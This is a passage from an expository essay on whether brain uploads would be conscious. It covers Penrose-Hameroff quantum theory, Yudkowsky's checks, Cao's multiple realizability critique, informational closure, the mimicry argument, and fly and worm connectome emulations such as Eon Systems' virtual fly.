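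It is also unclear where one conscious field ends. An electromagnetic field fades with distance but has no edge, and the fields of two people sitting together overlap. Hunt and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler propose that parts of a field belong to one mind if they oscillate in step and can influence one another quickly enough. This possible boundary depends largely on the pattern of interactions, so a functionalist could ask why the same pattern would not be enough in another medium.

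### Quantum events inside neurons

The physicist Roger Penrose bases his account of consciousness on a mathematical argument that some process in the brain does what no computer program can do. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argues that mathematicians can nevertheless see that such statements are true, so their understanding cannot consist in following such rules.

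He looked for it in quantum mechanics. A small particle can be in a superposition, which is a combination of different states, such as being in two places. When somebody measures it, they find only one of them. Penrose proposes that superpositions also collapse on their own, without any measurement, because of gravity. The expected time until collapse is about

τ ≈ ħ/E,

where ħ is a constant of quantum physics and E is an energy that grows with the mass involved and the distance between its alternative positions. An electron could stay in a superposition for an extremely long time, while a cat would collapse almost at once. Penrose suspects that the outcome of such a collapse is neither random nor computable.

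The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in the microtubules of the brain's neurons. These are thin, hollow tubes of a protein called tubulin, and they give the cell its shape and transport material through it. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, many tubulin molecules enter a shared superposition, other processes in the cell organise it, and each collapse is a moment of experience. For a collapse to occur every 25 milliseconds, the period of one of the brain's faster rhythms, E must be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. They estimated that this would take around 20 billion tubulin molecules.

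A digital copy could not contain such a moment of experience, because its memory would hold numbers describing a superposition while the matter in the computer stayed in definite states. Even storing those numbers would be impractical, since describing 300 two-state molecules exactly can require 2³⁰⁰ of them, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If Penrose is right that collapse is not computable, no program could reproduce its results.

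This last claim makes the theory less worrying for someone who fears a perfect but unconscious copy. If human understanding depends on something that cannot be computed, a digital upload should eventually do worse than the person at tasks that need understanding. Under integrated information theory, there may be no such difference to notice, because a computer that the theory counts as many separate fragments can still produce exactly the right behaviour.

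Under Penrose and Hameroff's theory, a machine would not have to be alive to be conscious. It would need matter that could stay in a superposition until gravity made it collapse, and those collapses would have to be organised as they are in neurons. An ordinary quantum computer uses superpositions, but that alone does not meet these requirements. Its designers try to protect the superpositions until the calculation is done and then end them by measurement, and they have no reason to use enough mass for gravity to cause the collapse.

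The best-known objection to the theory is that a superposition in a neuron would not last long enough. Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence, and neurons are warm, wet and full of constantly colliding molecules. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is 250 billion times too short for a collapse that takes 25 milliseconds.

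Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a superposition with a much larger separation than the one in their theory. Using what they considered the right figures, they calculated that the superposition would last between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. Even the longer time is 250 times too short for the theory, so they added effects that might protect the microtubule, such as layers of ordered water around it, and got 10 to 100 milliseconds.

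The first part of their reply is fair, since an objection should address the theory people actually hold. The second part depends on whether the protective effects exist in living neurons and are strong enough, which experiments would have to determine. If they don't exist or are too weak, brains do not contain the long-lived superpositions the theory requires, and a digital copy loses nothing by leaving them out.

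## Whether a copy could lose experience and still behave the same

A brain copy might leave out something such as a chemical, an electric field or the right kind of hardware. If any omission changes how the copy behaves, relatives or engineers should be able to notice a fault. If it doesn't, anyone who thinks the copy has lost its experience must explain how experience can depend on something that doesn't affect what people say about their experience.

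A copy that lost experience but behaved the same would be hard to explain, because people's talk about experience seems to be caused by experience. Someone complains of a toothache, for example, because the tooth hurts. If the pain was produced by a chemical that the copy leaves out, the copy should not complain, unless something else in it causes the same complaint. An unconscious copy that behaves exactly like the person therefore needs another cause for everything the person used to say about their inner life.

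Some theories avoid the difficulty by predicting that the copy would behave differently. If Penrose is right, for example, a digital copy should eventually fail at tasks that need understanding. Block's theory and integrated information theory both allow a copy that lacks experience but behaves the same. Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* gives one reason to take this possibility seriously. A state could hardly be a belief if perception never caused it and it played no part in reasoning or action, but an experience of green doesn't seem to depend on its role in this way. A copy might then keep all the person's beliefs about green without the experience. This makes the case easier to imagine, but it doesn't explain where the cause that replaces the experience would come from.

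### Yudkowsky's two checks

Yudkowsky argued in the 2013 LessWrong discussion *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?* that honest engineers would not produce a substitute cause by accident, and he wanted them to make two checks.

There are two ways to check a brain copy. The first is to test small parts. Engineers give a piece of a real synapse and its emulated counterpart the same inputs and look for any detectable difference. They can't do this with a whole brain, because noise would make even two runs of the same brain diverge. But they can repeat the test many times on a small part, and once the emulated version passes, they can use it throughout the model. The second check is on the whole copy, which should behave as the person did in ordinary ways and report feeling no different.

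Yudkowsky conceded that matching behaviour alone would not show that a copy was conscious. Someone might deliberately build a machine that talked as if it were conscious, and the causes of its talk might be nothing like the causes of ours. Matching the small parts could also fail, because the engineers might overlook some tiny property of synapses. But if that property mattered to consciousness, he would expect the copy to stop talking about consciousness or to have endless seizures. An unconscious copy would pass both tests only if the oversight removed the original cause of the talk and also introduced a new cause that happened to produce the same talk. He thought this was one of those "elaborate fears that don't actually happen in real life".

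One commenter replied that no coincidence was necessary. When a person reports seeing red, the immediate cause is a pattern of firing at synapses. A silicon copy that matches the firing will give the same report, whatever happens inside the synapses. If experience depends on what happens inside, the copy could have different experiences and be unable to report the difference. The commenter compared this to a kidney dialysis machine, which works without nephrons, the kidney's filtering units, but doesn't show that nephrons do nothing in a kidney.

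Another commenter answered that dialysis machines work because their designers set out to replace what kidneys do. If the designers had copied a kidney part by part and forgotten an important type of cell, the machine would have failed. Similarly, a brain copy made synapse by synapse, with no instructions to talk about experience, would presumably talk about it for the same reason people do.

The second commenter is right that if engineers forget a whole process that affects how synapses behave together, there is no reason to expect the remaining parts to make up for it. But the first commenter is right about the inside of a part that the engineers have matched. They designed that part to have the same effects as the original, so they supplied a substitute cause on purpose, even if they never thought about consciousness. Yudkowsky's checks therefore protect well against an overlooked process,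 but they can't settle a dispute with someone like Block, who thinks the chemistry inside the synapse is what matters.

This reply limits the evidence available to Block's side. If any mechanism with the same neural firing would have led people to say the same things, then nothing people have said about their experience is evidence that it depends on chemistry. The chemistry would still do something in a human brain, as nephrons do in a kidney, but the case for its importance would have to rest on other evidence.

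Yudkowsky also expected a person who lost consciousness in this way to notice. When a reader pointed out that some brain-damaged patients can't recognise their own condition even when shown convincing proof, he accepted that this could happen, but predicted that such a copy would become much worse at writing philosophy papers about consciousness. Another commenter suggested that memories of having been conscious might be enough for the copy to keep writing them. That seems possible for a while, at least for papers that repeat familiar ideas.

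### Adjusting a copy until it behaves

Yudkowsky's argument is about engineers trying to copy the brain's parts faithfully. In practice, the first version of an upload would probably have faults. Its builders could correct them either by taking better measurements of the brain or by fine-tuning the copy, which means adjusting its settings until it behaves correctly.

Suppose that a neuron's output is twice its input x, plus 3 units that come from a diffusing chemical:

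y = 2x + 3.

Suppose a neuron's output is 2x + 3, where x is its input and a chemical adds the 3. The builders leave out the chemical, so the copy's output is 2x. At a typical input of 3, the original gives 9 and the copy gives 6, so the copy seems sluggish. The builders fix this by increasing the multiplier from 2 to 3. The copy now gives 9 as well, but the chemical is still missing. At an input of 1, the original would give 5 and the copy gives only 3. If anyone notices, the builders can adjust other neurons to compensate.

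Fine-tuning removes much of the protection that the behaviour dilemma seemed to offer. The omission caused a fault, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the builders corrected it without restoring what they had left out. The new cause of the correct behaviour is not a coincidence, because the builders searched for it. If the copy first described music in a flat voice, and the builders adjusted it until its descriptions moved the family to tears, those descriptions would be poor evidence that it enjoyed music.

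Builders can improve an emulated synapse by adjusting it until it matches measurements of a real one, and Yudkowsky could welcome that. If they instead adjust millions of synapses until the whole copy satisfies the person's relatives, they may make the individual parts less accurate. The copy might still be conscious. A functionalist could say that the chemical's job was to raise the neuron's output, and that the larger multiplier now does that job, at least for typical inputs. The builders could also avoid adjusting the copy to make it talk about experience as the person did. If it still talked that way, its talk would be stronger evidence that it has experience.

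The same problem could arise after a copy had passed both of Yudkowsky's checks. One participant in the 2013 discussion expected companies to run uploads as cheaply as possible by replacing groups of neurons with more efficient algorithms that had no separate synapses. The uploads would say that they noticed no change, so the companies would have little commercial reason to stop.

### Cao's case that the fault would show

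Rosa Cao, who influenced Godfrey-Smith's view, thinks that silicon parts could not match the brain's. Her *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) challenges the idea that very different physical systems can have the same kinds of mental states. Hilary Putnam thought in 1967 that this was overwhelmingly probable. Cao thinks it is much less likely, because what a thing does limits what it can be made of. For example, the brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, but probably no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does.

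Gradual replacement assumes that a chip can take a neuron's inputs and produce its outputs. This sounds manageable if neurons only receive signals at synapses and either fire an electrical pulse or don't, but Cao argues that they do much more.

Nitric oxide is one of her examples. Most neurotransmitters cross the narrow gap at a synapse, but this gas passes through cell membranes and affects cells that have no connection to the one that released it. A chip would need to detect it at an enormous number of places. A software model would not need sensors, but it would have to track the gas throughout the tissue, and a wiring diagram doesn't include that information.

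Ion channels, tiny pores in a neuron's membrane, determine whether an electrical pulse travels along the cell or dies out. Some pulses stay in one branch of the neuron, where they can release neurotransmitter without affecting the rest of the cell. So for some purposes, the unit to copy may be a branch or a group of branches rather than a whole neuron.

Mental processes also have to keep pace with one another and with the outside world, so a part that gives the right answer too late has not done the same job. Slowing the whole copy and its surroundings together would solve part of this problem, but the parts would still have to be timed correctly relative to one another.

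Cao also counts a neuron's changes to itself among its outputs. Two neurons might send identical pulses today, but if only one of them adjusts its synapses as a result, they will respond differently tomorrow. A copy might do without such changes if it had to work for only a few hundred milliseconds, but it could not if it had to learn, remember and remain stable for years.

Cells use ATP, their main energy carrier, as a signal too, and neurons have receptors for adenosine, which is part of ATP. Neurons also respond to guanosine, a close chemical relative of adenosine, but the two molecules' effects only partly overlap. Replacing one energy carrier with another would therefore change signaling as well as energy supply.

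The forum essay *Is the mind a program* explains how evolution could produce such a tangle. A new mechanism usually builds on existing processes rather than appearing as a separate module, and later mechanisms come to depend on it. The philosopher William Wimsatt called this generative entrenchment. Human engineers usually try to keep a machine's parts separate so that they can change one without disturbing the rest, but natural selection involves no such effort.

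Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a huge amount of computing. Simulating all of a brain's chemistry and physics could take so much more that it would be impossible with the time and space available in our universe, even if it is possible in principle. This is a strong objection to copying a brain molecule by molecule, but a weaker one to copies that replace many molecular events with one simple rule. A builder would look for such rules wherever they exist.

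The brain's robustness suggests that some of its physical details can vary without consequences. Living systems keep working through constant disturbances, so the patterns that matter may be larger than the molecular details. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares a brain to a tornado that keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes. However, Cao doubts that other materials could reproduce patterns of this kind.

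### Spikes that protect the cell

Neurons often fire without any input, which is puzzling because every spike uses energy. In *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*, Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) propose that some of these spikes protect the cell from toxic by-products of its own metabolism.

Mitochondria make ATP from its spent form, ADP. In neurons, they stay ready to make more ATP at once because demand can rise suddenly. But when a neuron has little to do, it uses little ATP, and ADP runs short. The machinery that makes ATP then stalls, and electrons escape from it and form reactive oxygen compounds, which can damage the cell. A spike uses some ATP, which provides fresh ADP and restarts the machinery. Very heavy activity also produces the damaging compounds, so an overworked neuron benefits from firing less.

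In one of their models, a single number tells the neuron which danger it faces:

M = R × (A − A₀),

where R is the amount of damaging compounds, A is the level of ATP, and A₀ is the level at which R is lowest. If ATP is piling up unused, M is high and the neuron fires. If ATP is nearly exhausted, M is far below zero and the neuron stays silent even when other neurons are telling it to fire.

Chintaluri and Vogels then simulated a network of 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory neurons. When they switched off the outside input, activity collapsed. After a pause, some idle neurons fired to protect themselves, which set off their neighbours, and bursts of activity spread through the network. Without the metabolic rule, the network could sustain its own activity only over a much narrower range of connection strengths.

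If real neurons do this, a copy without metabolism would fire at different times from the original. That would support Cao's view that the brain's maintenance and its handling of information are part of the same process. However, Chintaluri and Vogels based their proposal on models and indirect evidence, and when they published it, nobody had observed damaging compounds building up in idle neurons. They suggested a direct test on Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that fire spontaneously. If an electric current stops these cells from firing, their ATP and damaging compounds should increase, and they should die sooner.

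Even if the test succeeds, the effect on behaviour might be small. Chintaluri and Vogels note that in a network with balanced excitation and inhibition, stray spikes can cancel out without affecting the information it carries. They also think the brain may use this background activity, in which case leaving it out would affect behaviour more.

Their simulation also shows how a builder might respond to Cao. It used simple neurons of the kind common in brain models and added only a metabolic variable that controlled an extra current in each neuron. An upload could use the same method to reproduce the effect of metabolism on firing without any ATP or any cells to protect, but Seth would say it still lacked the metabolism that mattered.

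### Perfect copies and good enough ones

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, distinguishes Cao's conclusion from Block's, which is easily confused with it. Block thinks biology contributes something to consciousness besides its function, while Cao thinks biology matters because it performs functions that nothing else can perform. Her argument is about whether another material could have the brain's organisation, and she says it is compatible with Chalmers's principle that the same organisation always brings the same experience.

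If Cao is right, a perfect copy in silicon is impossible, and so is a perfect copy that feels nothing. This is not very reassuring, because a real upload would differ from the person in thousands of ways but might still be good enough for their family and employer. Cao is open to the idea that machines could reproduce particular abilities under restricted conditions, and she cites some striking successes. Relatives only see a person exercise particular abilities, such as telling a story or recognising a face, so a builder who got enough of these right could satisfy them without reproducing the underlying organisation.

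Her argument also makes it harder to argue that such a copy would be conscious, because Chalmers's argument covers only functional isomorphs. The copy might still be conscious, since a person's brain also changes from day to day without losing consciousness, but supporters would need an argument that allows for some differences.

In the discussion of *Is the mind a program*, one reader suggested that a simulation could probably be conscious if it differed from its original no more than the original did when very short of sleep. This is a sensible standard for behaviour, but a tired person's brain still works by the same mechanisms, while a copy could be equally close in behaviour and very different inside. The essay's author replied that the movement of ATP, for example, depends on electric fields, ion channels and heat, so a model that ignored these would lose "causal closure".

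### When a coarse description is enough

Closure is a precise version of the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to find in brains. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds of closure that would make part of a natural system independent of fine physical detail, much as software is.

A coarse description is *informationally closed* if knowing the fine details would not improve predictions of its future. Let X be the complete past in full detail, Z the past as the coarse description records it, and Z′ the future of the coarse description. The condition is

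I(X; Z′) = I(Z; Z′),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A description is *causally closed* if someone can control what happens at the coarse level without checking the details underneath. Rosas and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent, although the result about control is guaranteed only if X includes everything relevant.

Imagine two neurons that are each either quiet or firing. The level of a nearby chemical is either low or high, and it changes at random at every step, as if by the toss of a coin. The table gives each neuron's chance of firing at the next step:

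| State now | Chemical | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Low | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Quiet | High | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Firing | Low | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Firing | High | 0.7 | 0.7 |

For neuron A, "quiet or firing" is a closed description. If the neuron is quiet, it has a 0.2 chance of firing, and measuring the chemical would not improve that prediction. A copy of A could therefore leave out the chemical.

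The description is not closed for neuron B. For someone who knows only that B is quiet, the best estimate of its chance of firing next is 0.4, the average of 0.2 and 0.6. Measuring the chemical would add about 0.12 bits of information about whether B will fire next.

If a builder copied B without the chemical and set the chance of firing from the quiet state to 0.4, the copy's firing would have exactly the same statistics as the original's over a long recording. But its firing would no longer depend on the chemical. If the chemical is only noise, the loss may not matter. If its level in a real brain reflected something like hunger, however, the copy would fire as often as the original but would not respond to hunger. Researchers who compared only the patterns of firing would miss this difference. They could find it by changing the chemical in the original and checking for a matching effect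 in the copy.

The builder could restore closure by adding the chemical to the model. In this example that is enough, because nothing else affects the chemical. In a brain, its level might depend on metabolism, which depends on blood flow, and so on. If these dependencies continue down to individual molecules, no level of detail that is practical to simulate would restore closure. If they end sooner, as they do in Chintaluri and Vogels's simulation, a few extra variables might be enough.

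Closure occurs in some model networks. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, trained networks of 400 simple neurons to store the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. When given a starting pattern, such a network settles on one of the stored patterns. The outcome depends on how closely the starting pattern resembles each stored one, not on which neurons produce the resemblance. Rosas used these resemblances to build several coarse descriptions of the network's state, then used each description to predict its own value 250 steps later. The predictions were much better than those from arbitrary descriptions with the same number of categories.

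The connections in these networks are symmetrical because a simple mathematical rule sets them, so the networks don't show that brains have closed levels. They do show what researchers could look for. Measuring closure in real neural tissue would turn much of the disagreement between Cao and her opponents into an empirical question.

Closure would not settle whether a copy was conscious, because it is about predicting and controlling what the coarse description includes. Chandaria and colleagues point out that supporters of electromagnetic and quantum theories of consciousness can accept coarse descriptions in general but deny that the usual ones keep the physical details that matter for experience. Even if a model of neural firing were perfectly closed, McFadden could still say that it left out the electromagnetic field.

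### Copies made from words and actions

Pelczar, by contrast, thinks even the brain's internal wiring doesn't matter. He imagines surgeons removing someone's brain and connecting the body by radio to a computer with an enormous set of spreadsheets. At each moment, the computer finds the row that matches the signals from the senses, sends the body the command in the next column, and opens the sheet named in the third column. The sheets make the body do whatever it would have done with its original brain. Pelczar thinks any system with the same inputs and outputs as a brain has the same mental properties, including conscious ones.

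If he is right, no copy could match a person's behaviour in every possible situation and be unconscious. Most functionalists disagree, because they think internal organisation matters. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) adds that consciousness may depend on how a system's activity shapes itself over time, which a list of inputs and outputs doesn't capture.

A copy trained only on records of a person would not meet even Pelczar's standard. Letters, videos and messages show what someone did in a tiny fraction of possible situations, and they omit most of what the person's senses were receiving. Pelczar could say that a system with similar inputs and outputs has a similar mind, but not that training on someone's letters guarantees the writer's mind. Yudkowsky's checks don't help either, because the builders have copied no parts of the brain and have matched only outward behavior,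 which he warned against.

Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober's mimicry argument explains why the copy's words would then be weak evidence of experience. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel says that a mimic has a noticeable feature because the feature resembles something else and an observer responds to the resemblance. For example, predators avoid viceroy butterflies because viceroys look like monarch butterflies, which are toxic. A monarch's wing pattern is good evidence that it is toxic, but the same pattern on a viceroy is not good evidence once we know that the viceroy is a mimic. The viceroy might be toxic too, but we would need other evidence.

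In people, fluent and appropriate speech is good evidence of consciousness. If engineers trained a system to speak this way so that listeners would respond to it as they do to people, the training already explains the speech, and we can't infer consciousness from it in the usual way. For a copy made from records of a person, the listeners are that person's family, and the whole purpose of the product is to resemble the person.

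Imitation is not always mimicry in this sense. A child who learns a new word by repeating it after an adult soon uses it to express real knowledge. The argument also does not apply to every AI system. AlphaGo, which became expert at the board game Go largely by playing against itself, learned to win rather than to look like a human player. Schwitzgebel thinks the argument would also lose its force for systems that learned mainly from success and failure in the world.

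He concludes only that a mimic's behaviour doesn't justify calling it conscious. The mimic could still be conscious. One of the 2013 commenters found it hard to see how a machine could talk convincingly about experience without simulating experience closely enough to have some. Training might indeed create the relevant organisation because it helps produce the right words. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the system, since its words would be the same either way.

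A copy that accurately reproduced a person's synapses would not be a mimic, because its speech would come from mechanisms copied from the brain. Fine-tuning blurs this distinction. If builders started with a scan and then adjusted the copy to match old recordings of the person, some of its speech would come from the copied mechanisms and some from the adjustments. If the copy said it was glad to be home, nobody could tell from the words alone whether the copied mechanisms or the adjustments had produced them.

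## What existing brain models leave out

Researchers can already run models of small brains, and they can remove particular processes from living brains to find out what those processes do. Both kinds of work help show what a copy could safely omit, but they concern neural activity, behaviour and memory, and neither measures experience.

### One ladder becomes several scales

Most of the experts Sandberg and Bostrom polled in 2007 expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Level 4 tracks each neuron's firing, and level 6 adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolic chemicals. John Fiala, who introduced the original version of this list of levels at the workshop, thought a copy would need at least level 4 to capture what is particular to one brain. Capturing everything that ion channels, proteins and unreliable synapses contribute to the brain's computations would probably take level 6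 or finer. Sandberg and Bostrom added that the first emulations might need more detail than later ones, because engineers would not yet know what they could leave out.

Zanichelli and colleagues replace the single ladder with separate scales for wiring, number of neurons, types of cell, learning, the detail of each neuron, neuromodulation and timing. A model can therefore score well on wiring and have no chemistry at all. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for their report (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), an emulation must at least include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish types of cell, and run at the timescale of neural firing. Its neurons can be "point" neurons, which have no branches or internal parts.

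This minimum is close to level 4, the coarse end of the range that the 2007 experts favoured, and the summary doesn't mention neuromodulators or learning. But it only tests whether a model counts as an emulation, and a model could pass and still be a poor copy. Zanichelli and colleagues say only experiments can settle which further details a good copy needs. When they rated existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, none scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every model.

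Models omit chemistry partly because researchers can't yet measure much of it. Electron microscopes reveal the shape of a synapse but little about its receptors or the ion channels nearby. Sensors that light up when they meet a particular signalling chemical exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulatory signals in these brains. Even electrical activity is hard to record in full:

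| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, from several individuals | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About a million |
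| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Tiny local samples |

Computers have run networks that approach the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and without a map of anyone's wiring. The best evidence about copying therefore comes from flies and worms.

### A neuron in two equations

In the best-known model of a whole fly brain, by Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Let v be the voltage across its membrane and g the input it is currently receiving, both in millivolts. They change according to

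dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀))/T and dg/dt = −g/τ.

V₀ is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how slowly the voltage responds. τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly the input fades. When another neuron fires, g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, upwards if the other neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage and input reset, and it cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

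Suppose a resting neuron has 100 synapses from an excitatory neighbour. When a signal from the neighbour arrives, g jumps to 27.5. The voltage rises for about nine milliseconds, peaks at −47.7 and sinks back, so the neuron stays silent. A second signal five milliseconds after the first changes the outcome:

| Time (ms) | Input g (mV) | Voltage v (mV) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5 | −52.0 | First signal arrives |
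| 5, just before | 10.1 | −48.2 | Input has faded, voltage is still rising |
| 5, just after | 37.6 | −48.2 | Second signal arrives |
| 7 | 25.2 | −45.7 | Voltage nears the threshold |
| 7.8 | 21.5 | −45.0 | Neuron fires and resets |

The equations have no term for neuromodulators, peptides, energy supply or learning. For example, if a chemical in a hungry fly lowered the firing threshold to −48 millivolts, the first signal alone would make the neuron fire after about six milliseconds. The model neuron can't respond to hunger this way because its threshold is constant. Fatigue and energy shortages also never affect its firing, and its synapses stay the same strength however many signals they carry.

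Shiu and colleagues do include the neurons that release dopamine, serotonin and octopamine (an insect relative of noradrenaline), which make up about 7% of the fly's brain. But the model treats them as ordinary excitatory neurons, which briefly make the neurons they connect to more likely to fire. It includes the wiring of the modulatory system but not the slow, widespread changes that the chemicals produce.

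### What wiring alone can predict

Shiu and colleagues built their model from 127,400 neurons in an early version of the FlyWire map of a female fly's brain. The published version has 139,255, according to FlyWire. They took the neurons' electrical properties from earlier studies and used software predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. They adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the tube through which a fly feeds.

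They then activated sensory neurons in the model and checked which other neurons responded. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring. They also used the model to identify the main neurons in a separate circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

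In the model, a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was very strong. This was surprising because earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. Shiu and colleagues tested the prediction by activating the neurons with light in living flies. As the model had predicted, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water but still extended it to sugar water 20 times stronger.

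In its largest test, the team activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and in flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four of them did. The model was right about 95% of the time, but because only 14 of the 106 types had any effect, always predicting "no effect" would have been right 87% of the time. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were correct. Excluding the largest test, 84% were.

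These are good results for such a simple model, and they suggest that a copy can do something useful without reproducing every molecule. But the behaviours are largely innate, each simulation covers one second, and most of the predictions are about whether a neuron matters rather than exactly when it fires. None of the tests required memory. Wiring is similar from one fly to the next, whereas someone's memory of a childhood home depends on details that differ between people.

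One of the failures involved a type of neuron called Usnea. Silencing it in living flies disrupts feeding, but it was unimportant in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can act far from the synapse. In Usnea cells only, they suppressed a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides. The flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, even though the wiring was intact.

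### A fly with a body

Philip Shiu later joined Eon Systems, whose chief executive announced in March 2026 that the company had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work more cautiously, as an integration of existing brain and body models. In the video, the virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stopping to clean off imaginary dust before walking on and eating.

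The brain is Shiu and colleagues' model, connected to a model of the fly's visual system. The body has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the simulated senses to the brain, calculates the brain's response and moves the body. Real flies have more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. Eon Systems uses only a few of them as controls: DNa01 and DNa02 for steering, oDN1 for forward speed, one type of neuron for grooming, and MN9 for eating.

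These controls adjust a separate walking program that moves the legs. Other software had trained that program to imitate real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each sensation excited the brain and how sharply a given amount of neural activity turned the body. The visual system was running, but Eon Systems calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did. Internal states such as hunger were largely missing, along with hormones and learning.

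Andregg said the fly's behaviour was 91% accurate. Shiu and colleagues reported the same figure, but theirs was the share of their predictions about feeding and grooming circuits that were correct. About two-thirds of the predictions came from the test of 106 cell types. Eon Systems' technical account does not compare the embodied fly's behaviour with a real fly's.

Carboncopies Foundation said that because the body had prepared routines, signals from a random generator or another species' brain could have looked just as convincing. The foundation also pointed out that the glowing neurons in the video belonged to the visual model, which did little to control the animal. Viewers could easily have thought they were watching the fly's brain decide to walk.

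In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to a simulated fly body. Random connections carried signals from the body's 148 sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's legs. The team rewarded this network for matching recordings of real flies and left the worm model unchanged.

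The result walked very much like a fly. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's brain, because all the learning took place in the network that controlled the legs. They conclude that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity". In its assessment, *eLife* called the evidence for this basic claim solid but asked for more extensive analysis.

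The preprint came out two weeks after Eon Systems' announcement, as The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* noted. It shows that realistic walking is no evidence for the brain model when trained software controls the legs. It doesn't show that the brain model contributed nothing to the company's fly, since Eon Systems connected the body to neurons with known roles, and Shiu and colleagues had tested the feeding and grooming circuits separately. Similarly, if engineers trained a speech program to turn the activity of a badly copied human brain into sentences the person would have said, the family might hear a familiar voice while the brain model contributed very little.

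The newest map fills one of these gaps. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the publication of the complete wiring of a male fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and the brain and cord come from a single animal (Janelia Research Campus, *Male CNS Connectome*). Modellers can now follow signals from the senses through the brain to the motor neurons, where Eon Systems had to substitute its own controls.

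Hobbyists soon posted videos of the new connectome playing computer games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most lacked a working loop from sensation to movement. One that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and barely used its visual input. Others had flexible software trained on top of the connectome, much like the digital sphinx. Mineault also wrote that virtual fly brains are not conscious, but he had no measurement that could settle the matter. The male map omits the same chemistry as the earlier one because it is still a record of which neurons connect to which.

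### Signals that bypass the wiring

Biologists published the first wiring map of *C. elegans* in 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi, Anuj Sharma and colleagues tested whether the worm's wiring predicts how activity spreads through its nervous system. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in living worms and recorded calcium signals, which indicate neural activity, from the other neurons in the head, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons.

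The signals often differed from what models based on the wiring predicted. When the team repeated the experiment with mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides, some of the signals disappeared. Many of these had passed between neurons with no direct synapse, and some had arrived in less than a second. Neuropeptides can therefore sometimes carry signals about as fast as a chain of synapses might, in addition to slowly changing background activity. The atlas of measured signals also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. Shiu and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect models like theirs to do badly wherever signals travel outside synapses.

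A builder could respond by mapping these signals too. Also in 2023, Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues drafted such a map for the worm by combining records of which cells make each peptide, which cells have receptors for it, and which peptides fit which receptors. The network was dense, and researchers had rarely studied several of its most connected neurons. The map could serve as a second table of connections. But a matching peptide and receptor show only that two neurons could communicate, so modellers would still have to measure how strong and how fast each signal is.

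### One circuit with several behaviours

Neuromodulators can also change what a fixed circuit does. *C. elegans* alternates between roaming quickly across its food and dwelling in one place to eat, and each state can last for minutes. Steven Flavell and colleagues showed in 2013 that serotonin promotes dwelling and a neuropeptide called PDF promotes roaming. Worms that could not respond normally to serotonin roamed for longer, and worms without normal PDF signalling dwelled for longer. When the researchers used light to switch on the chemical pathway that PDF normally activates, the worms began to roam for long periods.

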